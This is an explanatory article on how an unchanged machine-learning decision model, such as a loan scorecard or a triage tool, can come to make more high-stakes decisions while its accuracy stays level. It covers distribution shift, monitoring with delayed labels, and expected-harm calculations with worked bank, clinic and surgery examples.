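# When World Changes Push an Unchanged AI Toward More Consequential Decisions

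## Background: how a deployed decision model is judged and watched

Banks, hospitals and online platforms use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, which patient a nurse checks first and which posts to remove. Such a model is a formula whose numbers developers set using past cases with known outcomes. They test it on other such cases and then use it on new people, often without changing it for months or years. Meanwhile, the people and their circumstances change. An unchanged model can therefore start to make more of the decisions that do serious harm when they are wrong, even while its share of correct decisions stays the same.

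Understanding how that happens requires some terms. Lending is a good example for introducing them, because banks have scored applicants for decades and their regulators have described the scoring in some detail.

### From an application to a decision

In an invented example, Marta asks her bank for $8,000 to replace her car. The bank runs her application form and credit report through a scorecard, the simplest kind of decision model. FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the US bank regulator's examination manual whose text dates from 2007, describes how each answer earns points that add up to a score. In this example, Marta gets 25 points for a late payment last year, 18 for a card balance near its limit, 16 for only eight months in her job and 3 for six years at the same address. Her score is 62.

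The points are based on data from earlier borrowers. According to the same chapter, developers usually start with at least 1,000 accounts that went well, 1,000 that went badly and about 750 rejected applicants. They then look for the answers that best separate good accounts from bad. For ordinary borrowers, "bad" normally includes falling 90 days or more behind on payments.

Someone has to set a cutoff before a score can be turned into a decision. Marta's bank refuses anyone who scores 60 or more, so it refuses her. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) give the general rule in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*: for a case x with score s(x) and a cutoff τ, the decision is 1 if s(x) ≥ τ and 0 otherwise. Here 1 means "refuse". Many lenders give safe borrowers high scores instead, but the logic is the same. Some banks also have a human review middling scores.

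The cutoff is separate from the score, and the bank chooses it using its own criteria. Managers weigh the revenue from approving more people against the cost of the extra bad loans, as the FDIC chapter explains, and often include marketing and customer service expenses, but these criteria don't include how a refusal affects Marta.

### Counting right and wrong decisions

To judge whether a decision was right, the bank needs a label, which is the truth about the case that it learns only later. Here the label is whether the borrower defaults, meaning falls 90 days behind within two years. For the sake of arithmetic, we will assume there are 100 applicants, including Marta, and that the bank could find out whether each would default if given a loan.

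| | Would default | Would repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused (60 or more) | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Approved (below 60) | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Ten of the hundred people would default, so the base rate, the share of incoming cases that have the condition in question, is 10%. The nine people the bank refuses who would have repaid are false alarms, and the two it approves who then default are misses. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right. Here the bank makes 8 correct refusals and 81 correct approvals out of 100 decisions, so its accuracy is 89%.

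Two further measures are calculated separately for defaulters and repayers. Sensitivity is the share of true defaulters whom the scorecard flags, 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of repayers whom it lets through, 81 of 90, or 90%. Precision is the share of refused applicants who would really have defaulted, 8 of 17, or about 47%, so a refusal at this bank is wrong slightly more often than it is right. Such low precision is normal when the predicted outcome is rare, even with an accuracy of 89%, because a small error rate among 90 repayers produces about as many refusals as a high success rate among 10 defaulters.

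A bank that stopped using the scorecard and approved every applicant would have an accuracy of 90 percent, one percentage point higher than the model's.

The table also shows how the 17 refused applicants would have turned out, which no real bank can see. People who never got a loan cannot default on it, so these applicants have no labels, and if Marta is one of the nine false alarms, the bank will never know. The bank observes only the 83 approvals, 81 of which turn out well, and on those alone the model would look 98% accurate. Developers fill the gap by assuming how the refused applicants would have behaved, which lenders call reject inference. According to the FDIC chapter, they rely on assumptions because lending to people the bank would otherwise reject, just to improve the model, would cost too much.

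### Three ways the cases can change

All these figures describe one population at one time. When the cases a model later meets differ from those used to build it, researchers call the difference dataset shift or distribution shift, and they usually distinguish three kinds. Here X stands for the answers on the form and Y for whether the applicant defaults. P(X) is the mix of answers among applicants, P(Y) is the base rate, and P(Y|X) is the chance of default given a particular set of answers. The definitions below follow Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), who wrote *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* partly out of frustration with the field's inconsistent terminology.

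**The inputs change (covariate shift).** P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose the bank starts advertising to people in their first jobs. More applicants now have eight months with their employer, as Marta does, but someone with exactly her answers is as likely to default as before. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, note that some researchers call this "virtual" drift, because the best dividing line between good and bad risks has not moved. Overall accuracy can still change, because it is an average across all applicants and the scorecard is right more often for some sorts than for others. Accuracy falls if the newcomers cluster around a score of 60, where repayers and defaulters are hard to tell apart, and may rise if they score far from it. Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2022), in *DC-Check*, give the example of an eye-disease screening model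 trained on sharp images and then used on poorer ones.

**The base rate changes (label shift, or prior probability shift).** P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. Defaulters and repayers each look the same on paper as before, but a larger share of applicants are defaulters. If the base rate in the example doubles to 20%, sensitivity and specificity stay the same, so the bank refuses 16 of 20 defaulters and 8 of 80 repayers. Refusals rise from 17 to 24 per hundred applicants, precision rises from 47% to 67%, and accuracy falls only slightly, from 89% to 88%.

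Strictly speaking, the loan version is only an exercise, because Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve this second kind for problems in which the truth produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) treats lending as the reverse, with the borrower's behaviour producing the outcome. The natural example is medical. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) points out that during a pandemic, a patient with given symptoms becomes more likely to have the disease.

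**The relation between input and truth changes (concept shift, or concept drift).** P(Y|X) changes and P(X) stays the same. The same sorts of people apply and get the same scores, but their answers no longer predict the same outcomes. If employers in Marta's town begin laying off their newest staff first, eight months in a job becomes a worse sign than it was when the developers gave it 16 points. *Managing dataset shift* gives a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as the typical cause in credit.

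The three kinds of shift differ in which quantity stays fixed. In the pandemic example, P(Y|X) also changes, since the same symptoms now carry a higher risk, and a change in who applies for loans will usually shift the base rate along with the inputs. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) concludes that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish a base-rate shift from a covariate shift, so someone has to know or assume which quantity stayed fixed.

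In practice, P(X) and P(Y|X) may also change together. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set this case aside as rarer than the others and too hard to solve. Eight years later, Lu and colleagues wrote that the two changes occur together in many applications. The later view seems safer for lending, since a recession changes both who applies for credit and what their answers indicate about repayment.

### Watching a model in use

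After a model goes live, its owners generally run two kinds of checks. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) calls them verification, which tests whether the assumptions behind the model still hold, and validation, which tests whether the results are still good. A bank can start verifying immediately, but it can't validate until it has labels, meaning the actual outcomes.

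Verification compares current cases with a reference set, often the sample developers used to build the model or cases from a recent period when it worked well. One comparison checks whether the same kinds of people are applying, by testing whether inputs such as applicants' answers about time in job are distributed as they used to be. Another checks whether the model is giving the same mix of results, by comparing the share of applicants in each score band and the share the bank refuses. Banks commonly summarise such a comparison in one number, the population stability index.

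Neither comparison measures whether the decisions are right. A pure concept shift does not change P(X), and an unchanged model gives unchanged inputs the same scores, so both comparisons show no change even as more loans default. Monitoring can also raise an alert when the decisions are still sound. Leest and colleagues describe an online shop that gets an alert because page visits by younger users have dropped. The alert looks the same whether the cause is a harmless advertising campaign aimed at older shoppers, a competitor's sale that has really changed how young customers behave, or a broken data feed.

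Checking a model's results is simple in principle. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), non-binding advice that three US bank regulators issued jointly, calls this outcomes analysis, which means comparing the model's outputs with what then happened. A bank can look at whether default rates rise with the score, as they should, and whether they match the forecast. If the forecast for a given score was 1 bad account in 20 and the bank gets 5 in 20 (an example from the FDIC chapter), the scores need recalibrating. A bank can use this check to judge whether its decisions were right, or at least its approvals.

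Its results come late, though. With a two-year label, the bank cannot fully check its scores for this month's borrowers until two years from now. In the meantime, the FDIC chapter recommends benchmarking, or comparing the scores with another prediction, but warns that a disagreement between the two does not show which is wrong. Payment companies wait less, but *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) still describes observation windows of 120 days or more as common for fraud models. The problem extends well beyond finance. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a study for the US standards institute NIST based on workshops and a literature review, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) list missing labels among the main barriers to checking whether a system still works. They report that practitioners are also unsure what baseline to use and how large a deviation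 should prompt action.

A simulation in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows how the two weaknesses combine. Precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, but none of the monitors that worked without labels gave a reliable signal. An alarm on precision went off soon after the decline began if labels arrived instantly, and several steps late if they took a week. With delays of months or years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, it never went off within the simulated period. A single simulated case does not show how often this happens, but it does show that the absence of an alarm from an input monitor does not prove the model is still performing well.

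Ordinary monitoring is widespread, but it is hard to say how well it works in practice. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found that changes in inputs and in model outputs were among the properties organisations watch most often. Concept drift was watched least often, appearing in only two sources. Of the 78 sources that proposed a method or tool, 45 did not formally evaluate it and only nine evaluated it in live production.

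### What accuracy leaves out

Suppose the labels arrive complete and on time, and accuracy is still 89%. The bank knows from that figure that it is making 11 errors per hundred applicants, as before, but not how many are of each kind. If it raised the cutoff so that the scorecard wrongly refused six people instead of nine and accepted five defaulters instead of two, accuracy would still be 89%.

The standard measure of classification error, as Moreno-Torres and colleagues define it, assigns 0 to a correct decision and 1 to an incorrect one, without recording which kind of error was made. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for syphilis, where accuracy assigns zero both to treating a healthy person and to leaving a sick one untreated. Flores and colleagues weight each false alarm by c and each miss by 1 − c,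 and let R be the average weighted error per case. Accuracy equals 1 − 2R when c is one half. In the bank's case, nine false alarms and two misses at 0.5 each come to 5.5 per hundred, so R is 0.055 and accuracy is 0.89. Any other value of c would give a different R for the same decisions. Flores and colleagues observe that judging criminal sentencing by accuracy treats wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad.

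Even so, accuracy is widely used. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, the machine-learning conference ICML and the fairness conference FAccT, where it appeared in more than half the papers. This is stronger evidence about researchers than about banks or hospitals, where other measures are more established.

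Choosing a better c would repair only part of this, because errors of the same type also differ. Of the nine people the bank wrongly refuses, one wanted a larger television, while another, Marta, wanted a car to get to work and may lose her job without it. Accuracy counts each refusal as one error, specificity and precision count each as one false alarm, and sensitivity leaves both out because it is calculated only from defaulters. None of these measures includes a stakes weight, a number for how bad one error is compared with another. If next year's applicants include more people in Marta's position and fewer who want televisions, the bank can still make nine false alarms and two misses per hundred and report the same 89% accuracy, while its mistakes do considerably more harm.

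## What this shift is, and how it differs from other changes

The change at Marta's bank can also happen to a hospital's triage tool or a platform's content filter. Four conditions define it:

1. The model and its cutoff are the same as before.
2. Its accuracy is steady.
3. High-stakes decisions make up a larger share of its decisions than they used to.
4. The cause lies in the cases that arrive.

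A high-stakes decision does someone serious or lasting harm if it is wrong. The system's decision mix is the shares of its decisions that are routine, intermediate and high-stakes. Suppose the bank refuses 17 of every hundred applicants in both years, but the number of those 17 who need a car to keep their job rises from 3 last year to 9 this year. If the bank counts only the refusals of these people as high-stakes, the high-stakes share of all its decisions has risen from 3% to 9%.

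The bank can categorize a refusal on the day it makes it, because the category depends on what would follow if the refusal were wrong, not on whether it is wrong. The bank can therefore measure its decision mix without waiting the two years it takes to measure accuracy. But somebody has to choose the categories and collect the facts needed to assign each case, and some of those facts may be missing. For example, Marta's application form may not record how she gets to work.

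The first condition can fail without the user noticing, especially when a company rents its model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a paper on fairness audits of rented language models, distinguishes "version drift", where the provider changes how it delivers the same model, from "product drift", where the provider replaces or withdraws the model behind a name. The customer's records may show the same name throughout.

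The second condition needs a margin because accuracy also varies by chance. A model that is right 89% of the time will usually score within about two percentage points of that on a sample of 1,000 cases. Performance can stay steady even when the cases change a lot. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) reports stable performance on fraud data over four later periods, although between 54% and 70% of the 376 inputs had shifted and the share of fraud had moved moderately. Those figures don't show whether the decisions became more serious.

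This combination of conditions has no settled name, and the likely candidates already mean something else. *An End-to-End Approach for Online Decision Mining and Decision Drift Analysis* (2023) uses "decision drift" for various changes to the decisions in a business process, including changes to the rules themselves. "Prediction drift" is any change over time in a model's mix of outputs. *What Is Prediction Drift?*, a glossary entry from the software vendor FutureAGI, gives the example of a customer-support agent that goes from approving 8% of refund requests to 21%, possibly because someone edited its instructions. "Population drift" is closer in meaning. *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* uses it for the changes in applicants that make lenders update their scoring rules every few months, but the problem there is worsening performance.

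*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robotics, gives the closest account of this shift. It describes how longer routes, new schedules or a change of season can alter how often a robot meets each situation, while its performance in each stays the same. The survey measures the change by adding up how far each situation's share has moved and halving the total. In its example, the shares of four situations go from 60, 20, 5 and 15% to 40, 25, 20 and 15%, which gives 0.20. The robots' average success rate falls from 96.2% to 94.25% because much of the increase is in the situation they handle worst. If they had been equally good at all four, the average would not have changed.

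The survey adds that this number "is not itself a measure of risk". A shift of 20 percentage points toward harmless errands gives the same number as an equal shift toward crowded corridors.

### How it relates to the three kinds of distribution shift

A change in the inputs or in the base rate can produce a shift toward high-stakes decisions. For example, the bank's inputs changed when it advertised to people in their first jobs. If the new applicants are more likely than those they replace to need a loan to stay employed, and the scorecard is equally accurate for both groups, all four conditions hold.

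For the base rate, a short formula shows when accuracy stays level. If π is the base rate, then

accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity.

A model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is right 90% of the time at any base rate. If such a model selects patients for surgery and 10 in 100 have the disease, it selects 18, 9 with the disease and 9 without. If 30 in 100 have the disease, it selects 34, 27 with the disease and 7 without. The share of patients selected for surgery almost doubles, while the model's accuracy stays at 90%.

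The chance that a particular answer is wrong can change even more. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) held the sensitivity and specificity of several brain-scan models fixed and calculated what would happen if only the share of positive images changed. When 70% of the images were positive, as in the original data, 17% of one model's "yes" answers were wrong. If only 10% were positive, 81% of its "yes" answers would be wrong.

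The same event can count as a different kind of shift for two models in one hospital. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) compares a family doctor's patients with those of a specialist hospital, where more people are at high risk. One model predicts future heart attacks from age and cholesterol, which are causes of the outcome, so a move to sicker patients is a change in P(X). Another model uses chest pain to infer whether a heart attack is happening now. Chest pain is an effect of the heart attack, so for this model the same move is a change in P(Y).

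The change should also affect different measurements in the two models. For the first, van Amsterdam expects the predicted probabilities to keep matching outcomes, while the model's ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients changes. For the second, he expects the reverse. He checked this against 1,170 later tests of 342 heart-disease models and found that the ability to separate patients did vary more for models of the first type. Only 11 of the 342 models were diagnostic, so this gives little evidence about the second type.

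A pure concept shift leaves the model's scores, and so its mix of actions, as they were.

Another possible shift, which the standard scheme leaves out, changes only how serious a decision is. If the bank's form doesn't record whether applicants need a car for work, more people who do could apply, with the same answers and the same chance of default as earlier applicants. P(X), P(Y) and P(Y|X) would all stay fixed, so no test on the bank's inputs or outcomes could detect that its refusals had become more serious.

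### Five changes that look similar

The simplest of the other changes is growth. If the bank's applications double from 1,000 to 2,000 a month and the same sorts of people apply, its wrong decisions double from 110 to 220. High-stakes refusals also double, but their share stays the same. Musa and Ackerman (1989) give the general rule for software in *Quantifying Software Validation*. While a program and the way people use it both stay the same, the expected number of failures is λτ, where τ is the running time and λ is a constant. The bank can work out the extra errors from last year's figures, but only while the mix of applicants stays the same.

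A second possibility is that the same decision comes to matter more. Say Marta's town has three lenders and two of them close. The same people apply to her bank and it refuses the same ones, but a refusal that once sent Marta to another lender now leaves her without a car. This case is close to the shift described here, because a bank that sorted its refusals by their consequences would also see the high-stakes share go up. Only the fourth condition separates the two, since the applicants haven't changed. In practice, this means the bank couldn't find the cause by studying its applicants.

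People can also put a tool to a new use or stop overruling it. In *Board Oversight of AI*, a 2026 post on the Oxford law faculty's blog, Erpenbach argues that a system can keep its approval, its paperwork and its entry in the risk register while its practical role changes. In one example, a company adopts a model to summarise documents and later uses it to rank or screen them. In another, a tool meant to support a decision in effect makes it, because people defer to its output and the human check becomes a formality. This would happen at Marta's bank if a loan officer who used to overturn one in five of the scorecard's borderline refusals stopped overturning any.

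Erpenbach argues that this can happen, but she names no companies and gives no figures, so her post is not evidence of how often it does. She also lists provider updates, new data sources and a change of vendor among the causes, but not a change in the cases. That change differs from the causes she lists because the tool keeps the role its owners approved.

Finally, the model's own decisions can change who applies. Suppose that applicants with other options go elsewhere after one refusal, while people who urgently need the money apply again every few months. The pool gradually fills with people for whom a refusal is serious, partly because of the scorecard's refusals. Moving the cutoff would then change next year's applicants as well as this year's refusals, so the bank can't treat the pool as independent of its decisions, as it could if the change had an outside cause such as a factory closing.

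### A triage model that is never wrong

Imagine a hospital whose triage model makes no mistakes. On an ordinary day it sorts 200 patients, 10 of whom are severely short of breath. Every decision about those 10 is high-stakes because a patient wrongly told to wait may die, and one wrongly sent to intensive care may take the bed from someone who needs it. Then an epidemic starts, and 80 of the day's 200 patients are severely short of breath.

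All four conditions hold. High-stakes decisions have risen from 5% to 40% of the total, and accuracy is 100% on both days, so the model makes no harmful errors on either day. This is a good reason to leave harm out of the definition. The four conditions describe how much now depends on the model being right. Whether more people get hurt also depends on how often the model is wrong about serious cases.

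Patients may still come to harm. If the hospital has only enough nurses to see 30 urgent patients promptly, the other 50 will wait, even though the model sorted all 80 correctly.

No real model is this good, and a model's accuracy may not hold during an epidemic. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, point out that the symptoms of a disease may change along with its prevalence, for instance because of mutations or partly effective vaccines. In that case, ordinary monitoring might detect any drop in accuracy.

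### The objection that nothing has gone wrong

An obvious objection to the triage example is that the model is doing what its owners bought it for. A hospital with more severely ill patients should be making more urgent decisions, and it makes little sense to call a change in the world a fault in the AI.

Research on monitoring largely takes this view. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a monitor should ignore "benign" shifts, since needless alarms cause delay and expense. Their method gives a warning only when there is good statistical evidence that

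R_T > R_S + ε,

where R_S is the model's average loss on the original cases, R_T is its average loss on the new ones and ε is a tolerance that the user picks in advance. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) likewise defines a harmful shift as one that makes performance excessively worse.

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to models that classify rows of a table, and counts a shift as benign if accuracy drops by no more than about 4.8 percentage points. Accuracy dropped by 2.8 points on its credit-default data and rose by 2.3 points on its data on diabetes patients returning to hospital, so both shifts count as benign. A monitor that raises an alarm on either one gets a worse score. The 4.8-point threshold comes from a statistical bound for samples of 1,280 cases and does not reflect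 how much an error would harm a borrower or a patient.

By that standard, a shift toward high-stakes decisions is benign by definition, but only if every error counts equally. Podkopaev and Ramdas let the user choose any loss that has an upper limit. If the bank counted a wrong refusal of someone in Marta's position as ten times as bad as a wrong refusal of a television loan, the same test could give a warning with accuracy at 89%.

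### The reply, and how far it goes

The objection is right that the model is as good as it ever was, but people approved it, staffed the work around it and designed its safeguards for the old mix of cases. Suppose Marta's bank employs a loan officer with time to recheck three refusals per hundred applications. Last year that covered every refused applicant who needed a car for work. This year there are nine such refusals per hundred applications, so six people whom a mistake could seriously hurt get no recheck, even though the scorecard performs exactly as promised.

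Software engineers have worked with a version of this idea since the 1980s. John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, developed the operational profile, a list of what people do with a program and how often they do each thing. In *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, a StickyMinds article for software testers, Musa describes a call-forwarding service where 85 of 500 tests (17%) went to fax calls, in line with their share of use in the profile.

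Frequency matters because a fault does nothing until someone uses the part of the program that contains it. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, recalls a study of nine IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults were so obscure that each would cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Fixing a hundred of those prevents 0.02 failures a year. Fixing one fault that causes trouble every five years prevents 0.2. In a simple case, the chance that the next use fails is

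Σ F(x) P(x),

where P(x) is how often request x occurs and F(x) is 1 if the program fails on it and 0 if it doesn't. Two people running identical software can therefore have quite different experiences of it.

A test result can go out of date even when the software stays the same. *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing*, a 1995 paper by Wohlin, uses an invented telephone system as an example. Under the expected pattern of use, the system met its requirement of an average of 50 time units between failures. Wohlin then simulated a new pattern of use with the faults that remained after testing, and six of the first seven gaps between failures were 30 units or shorter. He proposed recalculating reliability in this way before a change in use takes effect, but wrote that the method needed more research.

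The parallel with a shift toward high-stakes decisions is only partial. Failures become more frequent in Wohlin's example but not at Marta's bank, so a plain reliability figure for the bank would stay level, as accuracy does. Musa and Ackerman suggest sorting failures into severity classes, which would let an engineer see serious failures increasing even when the total is constant. Zhao also separates reliability from safety, because frequent harmless errors make a system unreliable but not dangerous. At the bank, by contrast, errors have become more dangerous without becoming more frequent.

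Evidence about a system is still tied to the conditions in which someone gathered it. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* says that earlier findings don't all lapse on the day of deployment, but that none of them is "self-renewing". *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) similarly treats stability in a single headline measure as incomplete evidence in lending. Erpenbach proposes a "functional continuity review", a periodic check that a system still shapes the same decision and carries the same risk as when its owners signed it off. She doesn't discuss changes in the cases a system handles, but a bank that checked the risk carefully would find the shift.

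All this is a good reason to review the model again, whether or not the law requires it, but a much weaker reason to switch it off. A loan officer deciding by hand would face the same applicants and might wrongly refuse more of them. If the triage model labelled fewer patients urgent to match the number of nurses, ill patients would be left waiting, wrongly labelled as non-urgent.

The reply also depends on what the owners assumed. A hospital that planned for a bad flu season may have approved its model expecting something like the new mix, and then the objection mostly holds. If it planned for 10 urgent patients a day and 80 arrive, the reply is hard to reject. When Marta's bank approved the scorecard, it may not have recorded what share of its refusals were high-stakes. In that case, nobody there can show whether the approval covers this year's applicants.

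## How harm can rise while accuracy stays level

A bank or hospital that records its decision mix can estimate how much more damage its system's mistakes will do this year than last year. For each category of decision, it needs to know how many decisions the system makes, what share of them are wrong and how bad an error is. Multiplying these numbers, then adding up the results for all the categories, gives the expected harm:

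H = Σ N_k × e_k × w_k

Here N_k is the number of decisions in category k, e_k is the error rate in that category, and w_k is its stakes weight. The result is an average, so actual harm in any one month can be higher or lower by chance.

Statistics textbooks teach a close relative of this formula, the expected cost, though machine-learning papers rarely use it. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, writes it as

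EC = Σ c_ij × P_i × R_ij

where P_i is the share of cases that truly belong to class i, R_ij is the share of those cases that get decision j, and c_ij is the cost of that decision. If every wrong decision costs 1 and every right one costs nothing, EC is simply 1 minus accuracy. Ferrer's version can also give misses and false alarms different costs, and the formula for H can separate two false alarms as well, such as Marta's refusal and the television buyer's.

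### Example A: more serious calls to a clinic

In an invented example, a clinic uses a model to sort calls to its phone line. Last year, 900 of every 1,000 decisions were routine, such as how soon to book a check-up. Another 90 were intermediate, such as whether a sore wrist needs an X-ray, and 10 were high-stakes, such as whether chest pain needs an ambulance. Then the nearest emergency department closes, and sicker people start calling the clinic. The model and its cutoffs stay the same, and it still misjudges 5% of the calls in each category. The clinic gives a routine error a weight of 1, an intermediate error 10 and a high-stakes error 100.

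| Category | Weight | Decisions | Errors | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1 | 900 → 800 | 45 → 40 | 45 → 40 |
| Intermediate | 10 | 90 → 150 | 4.5 → 7.5 | 45 → 75 |
| High-stakes | 100 | 10 → 50 | 0.5 → 2.5 | 50 → 250 |
| Total | | 1,000 → 1,000 | 50 → 50 | 140 → 365 |

The model makes 50 errors per thousand calls in both years, so its accuracy stays at 95%. Expected harm rises from 140 to 365, about 2.6 times as high. Most of the increase occurs because two more of the 50 errors have a weight of 100 in the second year.

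The example assumes that the model is equally accurate on every kind of call, but accuracy can stay nearly level without that assumption. Suppose the model misjudges 10% of high-stakes calls in both years, twice its error rate on the others. Accuracy then falls from 94.95% to 94.75%, a drop the clinic could easily attribute to chance, while expected harm rises from 190 to 615. High-stakes calls are such a small share of the total that even a high error rate on them barely affects overall accuracy.

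Tests of real systems also show that ranking by accuracy can differ from ranking by weighted harm. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) tested 32 voice-AI setups on phone calls, including some where the caller's voice gave a reason not to do what they asked. It ranked the setups by accuracy and by severity-weighted risk per 100 calls. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.48, where 1 would mean the same order. The study compared different systems rather than different years, so it supports the general point about accuracy but not the story about the clinic.

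The same test also shows a weakness of weighted harm as a measure. Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni was among the three safest models even though it was right only 9% of the time. It asked for clarification on 73% of the calls that needed caution, and a system that keeps asking questions rarely does anything dangerous. If the clinic judged its model by expected harm alone, it might choose one that rarely does harm but doesn't help callers.

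### Separating the mix from the error rates

Error rates seldom stay exactly the same. Suppose the clinic's new callers have more obvious symptoms, so the unchanged model is now wrong about only 2% of high-stakes calls instead of 5%. Expected harm this year is then 215 instead of 365, which is still 75 more than last year. The clinic may want to know how much harm the new mix of calls added and how much the lower error rate removed.

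Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, published a method for this kind of problem in 1955. Demographers wanted to know why one population had a higher death rate than another. It might have more old people, or people of the same age might die at a higher rate. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out the two-part version, which multiplies each difference by the average of the other quantity. For the clinic, let h_k be the harm per decision in category k, which is the error rate times the weight. Then

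mix part = Σ (change in N_k) × (average h_k over the two years)

error-rate part = Σ (change in h_k) × (average N_k over the two years).

The harm per high-stakes decision fell from 5 last year to 2 this year, an average of 3.5. At that average, 40 more high-stakes decisions add 140 to the total harm. Sixty more intermediate decisions at 0.5 each add 30, and 100 fewer routine ones at 0.05 each remove 5, so the change in mix adds 165. The clinic made an average of 30 high-stakes decisions per thousand over the two years, and the harm per decision fell by 3, so better accuracy removed 90. Subtracting 90 from 165 gives the total rise of 75.

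Using averages is a convention that affects the answer. The mix would add 225 with last year's error rates and 105 with this year's. Kitagawa also had a three-part version with a separate term for the interaction. Here it gives 225 for the mix, −30 for the error rates and −120 for the two together. The last term is large because the lower error rate mostly benefits calls that the clinic didn't get before. A clinic should choose one version before it sees the results, since a manager who wanted to play down the change in callers could otherwise pick 105.

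The method needs only counts and rates. Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that researchers can use it without individual records, which helps when privacy is a concern.

Machine-learning researchers have developed similar methods for models with many inputs rather than a few categories. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) divides a change in a model's average loss into a part due to changes in P(X), the mix of inputs, and a part due to changes in P(Y|X), the relation between inputs and true outcomes. It compares P(Y|X) on a shared set of inputs. The clinic would likewise have to limit its comparison to the kinds of call it received in both years if one kind had never come in last year, because there would be no old error rate to average with the new one.

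An overall split can hide a group for whom the model has become much worse. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) looks for such groups after an expert sets the minimum group size and the smallest change worth finding. Its loss depends only on the true outcome and the model's output, so the bank would have to add a weight for stakes to apply the method to a shift toward high-stakes decisions.

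### Example B: a disease becomes more common

In Example A, more high-stakes decisions meant more high-stakes errors. When the base rate changes, high-stakes decisions can increase without an increase in high-stakes errors. For example, the model from the previous section that selects patients for surgery has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. It now screens 10,000 patients a year, and the share who have the disease rises from 5% to 20%. The hospital counts each selection for surgery as a high-stakes decision.

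| | 5% have the disease | 20% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 500 | 2,000 |
| Correctly selected | 450 | 1,800 |
| Wrongly selected (false alarms) | 950 | 800 |
| All selected for surgery | 1,400 | 2,600 |
| Wrongly sent home (misses) | 50 | 200 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

High-stakes decisions rise from 1,400 to 2,600, but wrong ones fall from 950 to 800 because the model has fewer healthy patients to select by mistake. The share of unnecessary operations falls from 68% to 31%. A hospital that applied the first year's 68% rate to the second year's operations would expect about 1,760 unnecessary ones, more than twice the actual number.

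Meanwhile, misses rise from 50 to 200. The missed patients are sent home, so a count of operations leaves them out. Sending someone home is also a high-stakes decision if a missed disease does lasting harm. If the hospital counted it that way, all 10,000 decisions would be high-stakes in both years, and its decision mix would not change.

Excluding cases where a system does nothing can leave a serious gap. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems on 100 cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for advice. More than 80% of the potentially severe errors were failures to recommend something the patient needed.

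Whether expected harm rises in Example B depends on the weights given to the two kinds of error. Suppose an unnecessary operation has a weight of 10 and a missed disease a weight of 50. Harm is then 9,500 + 2,500 = 12,000 in the first year and 8,000 + 10,000 = 18,000 in the second. But if the disease grows so slowly that the next check-up will catch it, a miss might deserve a weight of only 1, and harm would fall from 9,550 to 8,200.

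The exact numbers matter less than they seem to. The model makes 1,000 errors in both years, so 150 fewer false alarms must mean 150 more misses. The change in harm is

150 × (weight of a miss − weight of a false alarm).

Harm therefore rises if a miss is worse than a false alarm and falls if a miss is less bad. The hospital can tell the direction of the change just by deciding which error is worse, but it needs a weight for each error to calculate the size.

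Kitagawa's method gives different answers depending on how the hospital groups its patients. With weights of 10 and 50, harm rises by 6,000. If the hospital groups patients by whether they have the disease, the method assigns the whole increase to the change in patient mix, because the model misclassifies 10% of each group in both years. If it groups them by whether the model selected them, the method assigns about 4,930 to the mix and 1,070 to changed error rates. Both calculations are correct, but the method only divides up the total and can't by itself show what caused the change.

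### More harm from errors, and more harm prevented

To judge whether a rise from 12,000 to 18,000 is a reason to stop using the model, the hospital has to know what would happen without it. Ferrer suggests dividing a system's expected cost by the expected cost of the best policy that makes the same decision in every case. A result above 1 means people would be better off without the system.

If the hospital operated on nobody, harm would be 500 × 50 = 25,000 in the first year and 2,000 × 50 = 100,000 in the second. The model prevents 13,000 units of that harm in the first year and 82,000 in the second. In the second year, operating on everybody would cause less harm than operating on nobody, so Ferrer's ratio would use the figure for operating on everybody, which is 80,000. The ratio falls from 0.48 to about 0.23. The hospital therefore has more reason to keep the model in the second year,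 even though the model's errors do more harm.

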